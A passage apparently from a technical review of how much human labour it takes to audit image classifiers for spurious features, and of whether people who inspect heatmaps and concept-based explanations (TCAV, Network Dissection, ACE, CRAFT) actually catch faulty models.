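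The 16,000 hours are about nine years of full-time work for one person. This is probably an overestimate, because a single heatmap is quicker to read than five images with altered copies and a definition, and the reader wouldn't have to write a reason. At five seconds per heatmap, the job would take about 1,800 hours, which is still a year of work for a result that one GPU could compute in about an hour.

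The whole project cost more than $2,500, which leaves out the second study. That study needed another 25,000 judgements, each involving 15 heatmaps. At the same pay per task, it would double the bill, and its tasks look longer. The figure also leaves out the trial runs and the bonuses the researchers offered for detailed answers.

With five features and five readers, each class costs $2.50 and takes 19 minutes of work, so ten thousand classes would cost $25,000. The cost and time per class are the same for a thousand photographs or a million, which is a big advantage over reading individual maps for a team with a fixed set of classes and a growing number of images.

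Expert readers would cost considerably more. An ordinary worker can tell that water is not part of an otter, but may not know whether a bright patch on a chest X-ray is a sign of disease. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist costs $150 an hour and needs three minutes per judgement. The 25,000 judgements would then take 1,250 hours and cost $187,500. But a medical classifier may have only ten classes, and having five specialists judge five features for each class would take 12.5 hours in total and cost $1,875. Reading one map for each of 100,000 scans would take a single specialist 5,000 hours and cost $750,000. Experts are therefore affordable for auditing features, but hard to afford for checking every output. These estimates cover only the readers' time, not the accuracy of their judgements.

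### Auditing ImageNet in thirteen hours

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), needed much less labour. One machine-learning researcher went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, spending roughly 45 seconds on each class and less than five seconds on each of its ten candidate features.

The candidates were combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For each class, the team used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main patterns of variation in data, on the neurons' contributions to the class score. The score then splits exactly into

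$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$ to the score for class $k$. A component can pick out a subgroup of the training images. For "hummingbird", one component corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training photographs, with parts of a feeder in another 15%.

A computer did most of the selection. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, it started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels to increase that component's contribution. It then kept the ten components whose generated images the model assigned to the class most confidently. If a generated image shows a feeder without a bird and the model still confidently labels it a hummingbird, the feeder alone may be enough to trigger the label. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly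 showed something other than the class object, the five training images that most activated the component consistently showed the same thing, and their heatmaps were mostly off the object. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person's check reduced them to 322, in 233 classes.

Wang and colleagues give a similar estimate for the five-feature procedure: no more than 30 to 40 seconds per class for one reader with a suitable interface, or about 8 to 11 hours for ImageNet. Both estimates come from teams timing their own methods, and a new reader would probably be slower. Still, the estimates suggest that much of the 310 hours went on using five readers, explaining the classes to them and collecting written reasons.

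The 13 hours also exclude the time spent confirming what the researcher found. Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of the spurious features and collected 75 photographs for each that showed the feature without the class object. Two people had to agree on every photograph, which required at least 15,000 more judgements. At five seconds each, these would take 21 hours.

The team selected those photographs partly because models had misclassified them, so the high error rates on them are to be expected. For a smaller test in the supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), the team collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, canals with buildings, and US flags without using any model to choose them. None contained the class object, but the adversarially trained model labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole".

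The first audit flagged 357 classes and the faster second audit flagged 233, so at least 124 classes appear only on the first list. This is partly because Neuhaus and colleagues were looking for features that can trigger the label by themselves, a stricter standard. But they also report that the earlier audit had found no spurious feature in 46 of the 100 classes they selected for confirmation, including "hummingbird". This comparison would exaggerate the gap if it used only the first round of labels, which covered 232 classes. When people read five or ten features for a class and find nothing wrong, that is therefore weak evidence that the class has no spurious features.

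### Using the same labels on other models

Reusing human judgements saves work. Singla and colleagues used their masks to test 42 models without asking people to read any new heatmaps. They added noise to the part of each image that a mask covered, or to everything outside it, and measured the fall in accuracy.

In the first round, a standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. When Singla and Feizi added noise to areas that workers had marked as spurious, such as the water, accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points when they added noise to parts of the bird.

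Noise tests are a poor way to compare models because some models are trained on noisy images and are less affected by noise as a result. Wang and colleagues replaced the noise test with one that uses only natural images. They ranked the images in each class by how strongly each image activated the spurious neurons, then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images. All 89 models they tested were less accurate when the spurious cues were absent, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points.

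The models also tended to have trouble with the same classes. Between pairs of models, the class-by-class gaps in accuracy had an average correlation of 0.69, so roughly half of the variation is shared (0.69² ≈ 0.48). The real overlap may be greater, because each gap depends on only 20 images and is therefore noisy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data influence these biases far more than the training method does. Zero-shot CLIP models, which learned from captioned images instead of ImageNet's labels, agreed least with the rest. This fits that conclusion, and it means old labels are a less reliable guide to models trained on different data.

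Neuhaus and colleagues also use the labels to correct other models. For each spurious component, their method finds the direction in the new model that varies most closely with it across the training images and removes that direction's positive contribution to the class score. This requires no retraining or new labels. They measured the benefit with AUC, here the chance that a model gives a higher class probability to a real image of the class than to an image with only the spurious feature. In the model they had used to find the features, the average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763. In one of the strongest models they tested, it rose only from 0.919 to 0.925. That model had less to correct, and its directions may also have matched the spurious components less closely.

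All the features in each audit came from one adversarially trained model. If a newer model relies on a cue that the original ignored, people never saw that cue. Wang and colleagues argue that the missed cues are mostly patterns with no meaning to humans, and they cite the high correlation between models. But they calculated that correlation using only cues the original model had found, so it doesn't measure how many cues are missing. With reused labels, checking a new model for known problems takes little work, but finding new problems means repeating the search.

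Labels are also hard to transfer between classes. A neuron that responds to mountains is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for "valley" and "volcano". Wang and colleagues report that 63.8% of the spurious features are core for some other class.

### Flaws inherited from unsupervised models

Many developers now build classifiers on top of a model that someone else trained without labels. Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* that such models can also rely on spurious features, and that systems built on them inherit the flaws. These flaws can come from training data that the developers have never seen.

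In principle, one published audit of what the shared model's features respond to could save work for everyone who uses the model. But an unsupervised model has no classes to judge those features against, so each team would still have to decide which ones are spurious for its own application.

Reading the saliency maps for a small application need not take long. Wang and colleagues took a fixed, adversarially trained model and added a new final layer, which they could train in minutes, to classify faces by gender and race. They inspected 15 features for each class and found at least one spurious feature in every class, including suits and ties for "male". The two gender classes and five race classes had 105 features in total. At 45 seconds each, one person could read them in about 80 minutes.

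### Cues without a location

A heatmap shows where a cue is, so it is much less useful for a cue that has no particular place in the image. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss non-spatial signals such as gender or race. Wang and colleagues found an example in a classifier that distinguishes blond from brown hair. The heatmaps highlighted faces instead of hair, which was suspicious but did not show which property of the faces mattered. Comparing the images that activated the feature most with those that activated it least revealed the cue, because the two groups differed in skin colour. Readers are more likely to notice such cues if they see the least activating images as well as the most activating ones, but they then have more images to examine.

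Even when a cue has a clear location, a heatmap doesn't show whether the model is using its colour, texture or shape. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing one property at a time. They turned the area grey, blurred it, or cut it into patches and rotated them. Colour mattered for recognising a European green lizard, while the shape of the books mattered for recognising a bookcase. These tests use the existing masks and need only more computation.

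Frequency shortcuts are harder to see. An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies for fine detail. A model may rely on a few of these frequencies to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), note that earlier methods for finding such shortcuts took too much computation to use on large datasets, and propose a more efficient one. Heatmaps would still be of little help to the people checking the results. A frequency pattern can extend across the whole image, including the object, so the map may highlight the object and look normal, and someone could miss the shortcut even after spending 16,000 hours reading a map for every training image.

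## Do people who inspect explanations catch faulty models?

Those 16,000 hours would be worthwhile only if readers noticed the faults they were shown. To measure how often readers miss faults, researchers can plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it. The ImageNet audits couldn't measure this because nobody has a complete list of the cues that an ImageNet model relies on.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in models for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of a single class. For example, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They trained other models on images with a pair of vertical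 stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they took clean images that the model did not assign to the altered class $j$, added the cue, and measured how often the prediction switched to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{model predicts } j \text{ with the cue} \mid \text{model does not predict } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

If 900 of 1,000 such X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag appears, the score is 0.9. A model scoring above 0.85 counted as spurious, while a normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three cues in every class. The tests therefore compare models that rely almost entirely on a cue with models that hardly use any of them. A model like the horse classifier, which used the tag on some images and the animal on others, may be harder to catch.

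### Comparing the maps

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and gives identical images a score of 1. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

Their known-signal measure compares a spurious model's map of an image that contains the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The unknown-signal measure compares a spurious model's maps with a normal model's maps on images without the cue. If the two look alike, nothing in the maps will alert the user. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images that do contain the cue. High similarity is bad here too, because a normal model ignores the cue and its maps should look different. For the hand X-rays, the values were:

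| Measure and cue | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | high | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal, tag | low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Known signal, blur | high | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal, blur | low | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
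| False alarm, blur | low | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag, but it also had the most false alarms. It may have outlined the tag's sharp edges whether or not the model used them, which would fit its failure in the parameter-randomisation tests. None of the methods could show reliance on the blur, even when the blur was in the image, and the best result for blur on any of the three tasks was 0.35.

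False alarms for the tag were worst with dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal models' maps with the ideal map that highlights only the tag. With plain gradients, the normal models' maps were slightly closer to it (0.76) than the maps of models that relied on the tag (0.71), so anyone reading them would have had as much reason to reject a normal model as a faulty one.

The unknown-signal values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal reliance on the tag when the tag is absent. But values of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak similarity on their scale, so the spurious and normal models' maps did look different. An auditor couldn't use that difference, because an auditor normally has only one model and no normal version to compare it with. The study of ECG classifiers also found that networks can produce different maps when only the random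 seed changes, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the tag without knowing how similar two normal models' maps are.

The paper also tested TCAV, Kim and colleagues' method for measuring how sensitive a class is to a concept. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when someone tested for those concepts, but it missed the blur even then. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models, so a radiologist who tested only anatomy would have found nothing wrong. ACE, which discovers concepts automatically by grouping image segments, didn't solve the problem either, because its segmentation step picked out the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

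Another kind of explanation, training-point ranking, lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. If a model relies on the tag and the test image has it, more tagged images appear near the top of the list. But the user has to choose a tagged test image and then notice what the top images have in common.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. A randomly chosen group received a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, a training-point ranking or, as a control, only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

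| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people rated the spurious model 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they saw any of the explanations. A 3 is the middle of the scale, which is a poor basis for stopping a release. Training-point ranking also lowered the rating of the normal model, so it made people more sceptical without helping them tell the models apart. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median rating of the spurious model below the midpoint.

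Unwarned users of SmoothGrad and TCAV rated the normal model one point higher than the spurious one, so the term "ineffective" in the paper's abstract is slightly too strong for these ratings. But one point may not mean much, because people with a warning and no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, presumably by chance.

### Why it helps to know the cue

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on hospital tags can choose X-rays that have them, request the map for the pre-puberty class, and check whether the map highlights the tag. An auditor without that suspicion will catch the fault only if the sample happens to include the cue, the map happens to be for the class that depends on it, and the auditor recognises the cue as a problem.

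A small random sample will probably include a cue that is common. If a fifth of horse photographs have a copyright tag, a random sample of ten will include at least one tag 89% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). If only 1% have a tag, ten photographs will include one about 10% of the time, and an auditor needs about 300 photographs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The unknown-signal measure uses only images without the cue, which makes the task harder than it would be for someone who doesn't suspect a cue but may still see images containing it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found copyright tags they hadn't suspected, but the tags were in their test images. The ImageNet audits made rarer cues easier to find by selecting the images that most activated each feature. Adebayo and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that users must know about a visible signal beforehand, though the signal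 does need to be in the images users inspect.

Knowing the cue also makes the explanation less necessary. Anyone who suspects the tag can paste it onto 1,000 images and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues computed the spurious score. This takes 2,000 forward passes, or two seconds at the speed assumed earlier, and the result is much easier to interpret than a heatmap. TCAV is still useful for cues that are hard to paste in, such as a patient's age. Heatmaps would be most useful when nobody suspects the cue, but people in the study did not reliably reject the faulty model in that situation.

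### A trained classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised these similarity measures and proposed another test. They made heatmaps of pure noise, which contain no information about the model, and these scored 0.996 on the unknown-signal measure. Ideal heatmaps, which highlighted the cue whenever the model relied on it, scored 0.991. A measure that scores a perfect method and a useless one almost equally is little help in comparing the methods in between.

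Their own test uses a classifier in place of a human reader. They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes and three planted cues: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from. They scored it by its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing gives 50%.

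With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% of the time on the other. With concept-based explanations, it was right only 57% to 74% of the time across both. Most surprisingly, when it saw only heatmaps of images that had no cue and belonged to classes the cue had never affected, it was still right 59% to 69% of the time on the first dataset and at least 98.4% on the second. Yet Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing obvious in the second dataset's maps that a person could use.

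The two papers' results are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues found that people do not reliably notice the fault, and Cardozo and colleagues found that the maps still contain information about it. The classifier also had labelled examples from 140 models, half of which relied on the cue used in the test. No auditor has such examples, and nobody can collect them for a cue that nobody has thought of. Training 200 copies of a model is practical when the images are simple shapes, but not when the network is large.

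An accuracy of 60% from one heatmap is weak, but a model can produce thousands of heatmaps, and pooling the classifier's answers might give a much more reliable verdict. The gain depends on how independent the classifier's errors are, and it may well make the same errors on heatmaps from the same model.

### Guessing ages with real and random heatmaps

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Most groups saw a model's guess before making their own, and some also saw a heatmap. This task was closer to an output check than to an audit, such as judging whether to release a dog classifier.

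The guesses always came from the same fairly accurate model, but the heatmaps did not. One group saw genuine Integrated Gradients maps. Another saw maps from a second model, which had learned to use the brightness of the background. A third saw random hot spots near the edge of the picture. The average errors were:

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
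| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and genuine heatmap | 8.0 |
| Guess and heatmap from the background model | 8.5 |
| Guess and random heatmap | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's prediction reduced people's error, but adding a heatmap of any kind made no significant difference. The trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year. Presenting the model as a fallible robot called Pat, with no explanation, also reduced the error to 8.0 years.

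Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close participants' guesses were to the model's. Random maps did not significantly reduce trust, even when the model's guess was poor. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for how clear and reasonable they were, compared with 5.37 for the genuine ones. One participant who saw random maps said the model did a poor job of recognising the face, but went along with its guesses because the ages sounded mostly correct.

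Participants who ignored the map and kept the model's guess were behaving sensibly, because the model was fairly accurate and only its explanation was wrong. The trial is therefore better evidence that people don't use heatmaps much than that they can't recognise a bad model. The result for trust is also imprecise, since the random maps could have moved people's guesses away from the model's by as much as 1.48 years, which Chu and colleagues acknowledge would be a sizeable effect.

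One of the extra conditions had a more encouraging result. The researchers read 200 heatmaps, counted which regions were highlighted most often, and told participants to look at the area around the eyes and at lines on the face. Participants who got this advice, without seeing the model's guesses, were 1.2 years more accurate than those working alone. Showing people a heatmap for each photograph, also without guesses, had little effect. However, the advice taught participants about judging age, not about faults in the model.

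### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians have more at stake and more relevant knowledge. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians used each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's breathing failure.

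Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and whose heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density.

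Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points, roughly a fifth of the harm (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Because that interval includes both no benefit and recovery of more than half the harm, Jabbour and colleagues are a little too firm when they write that explanations "did not mitigate" it.

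The clinicians had to realise that bone looks different in older people, and that the model might be using this difference, to connect a hot spot over the ribs with age. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so most had no reason to look for such a pattern. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites the trial and says there is only thin evidence that heatmaps can make up for a model's opacity.

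### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Some newer studies find benefits, mostly small or indirect. The largest study, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), asked 4,302 online participants to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved performance. But the participants were reading text, so they could compare the explanation directly with the report. Better overall performance also doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

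*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports that when an AI reading chest X-rays was wrong, participants with explanations designed for checking looked back and forth between its output and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. They also rejected more of the wrong advice, but the paper treats that difference only as context. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), a study of AI that recognises genetic syndromes from faces, wrong predictions reduced participants' confidence by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. A larger drop with explanations is what one would hope for, but the standard errors were large.

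A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. It reached 88.5% after they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, but this further gain was not significant. Because the heatmaps came last, even that small rise could partly reflect another look at each scan.

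Most of these results measure the combined accuracy of a person and a model. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), this can change because people rely on the model more or less, without understanding it any better. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested something closer to understanding. Their participants judged a simulated AI that decided whether people on railway tracks were in danger. The researchers explained each decision by showing other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If those images all had the same background, it meant the AI was using the background, which is irrelevant to the danger. Participants generally didn't mind this and sometimes preferred it. They did rate the AI higher when it used relevant features, such as the person's distance from the tracks, so they were paying attention to the images.

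People can be just as uncritical with text. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, showed 56 people ten reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. In five of the reviews, the highlighted words were chosen at random, excluding those that most affected the model's classification. Participants rejected an average of 2.41 of these five explanations. They may have invented a connection between the random words and a classification that was probably correct.

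### What more reviewers and more time would fix

More reviewers help when a fault is visible and people miss it through inattention. Suppose each reader has a 30% chance of noticing a spurious feature, independently of the others. With five readers, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. Under a majority rule, like the one in the first ImageNet audit, at least three of the five must notice, and the chance falls to 16%. Adding readers under this rule would lower it further. Acting on a single objection catches far more faults but also produces more false alarms. If each reader wrongly objects to 10% of sound features, about 41% of sound features will draw an objection from at least one of five readers.

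These calculations fail if readers tend to miss the same faults. When the map doesn't show the blur, the fifth reader is no more likely to find it than the first. The same is true when every reader sees the highlighted ribs but none thinks of age, or when they all consider a railway background reasonable to use.

Expertise reduces the errors caused by wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, so the readers had reason to trust the system, as they would with a mostly accurate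 product in practice.

More time helps auditors most, because they can use it to read enough images to find a rare cue, compare classes, and edit images to test a suspicion. With the biased pneumonia model, they could compare predictions for older and younger patients with healthy lungs, which would make the effect of age obvious. A clinician with one patient and one heatmap can't make that comparison, even with more time.

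## How much labelling do concept-based methods need when classes, datasets or models change?

The heatmaps of the biased pneumonia model showed a hot spot over the ribs, and clinicians had to work out for themselves that it meant age. A concept-based method names the cue, which leaves less to guess, but people have to supply the name. They do this either beforehand, by collecting or outlining examples of each concept, or afterwards, by looking at what a computer found and naming it.

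### Testing for a concept with thirty pictures

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the method that Kim and colleagues used to test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", needs examples beforehand. The user collects about 30 pictures of the concept, fits a CAV for it in one layer, and counts how often a small step along the CAV raises the class score. If $X_k$ is the set of pictures of class $k$, and $S(x)$ is the derivative of the class score along the CAV for picture $x$, the result is

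$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If $S(x)$ is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the concept's score is 0.9. The formula uses only the sign of $S(x)$, so a concept that barely raises the zebra score in those 90 pictures gets the same 0.9 as one that raises it a lot.

The significance test, which compares the average score from about 500 CAVs with 0.5, removes unstable concepts. In one layer, for example, dots had a high score for zebras, but the test rejected them. A concept can still pass the test without being important. If the scores from 500 runs had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average would be about 0.009. An average of 0.53 for stripes would then pass easily, even though stripes would lower the model's zebra output in nearly half of the pictures.

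Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Tests on pictures without captions showed that some networks relied on the caption more than others. For cabs and cucumbers, the two classes they report, the TCAV scores closely matched these results.

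### Twenty concepts, three layers and five models

A team usually has to test several layers, because linear classifiers recognise colours well in every layer but recognise objects and people better in the later ones. The table below shows the work required for 20 concepts in three layers, with 30 pictures per concept and 500 runs.

| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Concept pictures to collect | 600 | 600 |
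| Linear classifiers to fit | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| TCAV scores for 10 classes | 600 | 3,000 |
| TCAV scores for 1,000 classes | 60,000 | 300,000 |

At ten seconds per picture, one person could collect all 600 in under two hours. The random pictures need no labels. If fitting a classifier takes a tenth of a second, each model adds 50 minutes of computing and no labelling. The derivatives also take little computing, because one backward pass per picture and class gives the gradients in all three layers, and the computer can then multiply them by every CAV.

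With many classes, reading the scores takes more work than collecting the pictures, and the significance test becomes harder to trust. Kim and colleagues correct for only two hypotheses, which lowers the threshold from 5% to 2.5%. If none of the concepts mattered to any of the 1,000 classes, about 1,500 of the 60,000 scores would pass by chance. A team working at this scale would need a stricter threshold.

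To explain another class of the same model, the team can reuse both the pictures and the CAVs. It only has to compute new derivatives and add any new concepts relevant to that class. If the developer added the class by retraining, however, the activations have changed, so the team has to fit every CAV again.

A new dataset can require more labelling. Striped shirts from a search engine, for example, may be poor examples of stripes in microscope images. In medical applications, an expert also has to label the examples. Kim and colleagues used concepts such as microaneurysms and laser scars to test a model that grades diabetic eye disease, and most people couldn't pick these out in a photograph of the retina.

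### Naming every unit from outlined pictures

TCAV tests for concepts that someone has chosen. Network Dissection instead compares every unit in a layer with a large set of labelled concepts. A unit is one channel of a convolutional network, a grid of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses Broden, a dataset that merges five existing ones and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. Broden has over 60,000 images, according to *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019). In most of them, annotators outlined the exact pixels of each object or part.

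The computer runs all the images through the model and marks the places where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. For unit $k$ and concept $c$, it compares the marked area $M_k$ with the outlined area $L_c$ across the dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 2,000, and 150 pixels are in both. The score is 150/2,850, or 0.053. The threshold is 0.04, so the unit counts as a dog detector, even though 85% of what it marks isn't a dog. If several concepts pass, the unit is named after the one with the highest score.

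Network Dissection's names for units are better in later layers. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, people found a good description for 194 of the 256 units. Raters accepted Network Dissection's name for 71% of those 194, compared with 91% for the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of its names.

A new convolutional network needs no new labels, and at the speed assumed earlier the forward passes take about a minute. But the number of useful names may change a lot. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated one layer's activations, which mixes the units together. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though a network that undoes the rotation in its next layer makes exactly the same predictions.

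A new kind of image requires the most new labelling. If outlining everything in a picture took ten minutes, 60,000 pictures would take 10,000 hours. Collecting 30 example pictures for each of the 1,197 concepts, at ten seconds a picture, would take about 100 hours. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its dataset. For example, a unit that responds to hospital tags gets no useful name if nobody outlined hospital tags.

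### One model and two labelled datasets

The labelled images also affect the explanation when the model stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). They first used a simple method that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts present in each image. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

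Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of the 123 units compared, depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal. It labelled one unit a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Classifiers fitted on each dataset to obtain CAVs for 32 concepts recognised the concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

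Some of that difference probably comes from which pictures were sampled rather than from the datasets, since CAVs trained on two halves of the same dataset would also differ. Comparing such halves would provide a useful baseline. Different directions can also produce similar TCAV scores. The hockey arena result is harder to dismiss, because there the final explanation changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's training data, but they admit that few such datasets exist. Most teams in a new field would therefore have to label their own.

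They also question whether models use the concepts that appear in their explanations. If "bathtub" is harder for a network to learn than "bathroom", the network may not be recognising bathrooms by their bathtubs. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from a network's features and measured average precision, adjusted so that rare and common labels are comparable. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, toilets 39.9% and bathtubs 11.1%.

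This is a good reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation is wrong. Broden averages 491 images per object, while the scene classifier's training set has more than 4,000 per class, so part of the gap may come from the amount of data. A network could also combine several unreliable signs of a bathroom into a reliable one. If Ramaswamy and colleagues are right that explanations should use only easily learned concepts, a team would have to drop many of the concepts it had paid people to outline.

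### Letting a computer find the concepts

Automatic discovery removes the need for concept examples. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which starts from 50 pictures of one class. It cuts each picture into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then enlarges every segment to the normal input size, runs it through the model and clusters the segments by their activations. After removing outliers, it treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

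ACE produces 7,250 segments per class, so covering 1,000 classes takes about two hours at 1,000 forward passes a second. The clusters were also coherent. When 30 people had to pick the odd image out of six, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts from Broden.

Participants agreed less about what to call the concepts. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked them for one word, an average of 56% gave the most common answer or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses faces.

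Someone also has to decide whether the model may use the concept. ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked, which explains the ranking but doesn't settle whether the model's use of jerseys is acceptable.

ACE can miss cues that its segments don't isolate, and it can also miss rare ones. If 1% of horse pictures have a copyright tag, a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including a tagged picture. If just one picture in the sample has the tag, the clean-up step will probably discard the tag as an outlier.

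Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, object that ACE fills the space around a segment with a neutral value, which can itself affect the model, and that it puts each segment in only one cluster. CRAFT uses ordinary rectangular crops and lets each one contain several concepts. It stacks the crops' activations in a matrix $A$ and looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, such that

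$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose a layer has two neurons and CRAFT finds the concepts $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. A crop with activations $(4, 5)$ then contains two units of the first concept and three of the second.

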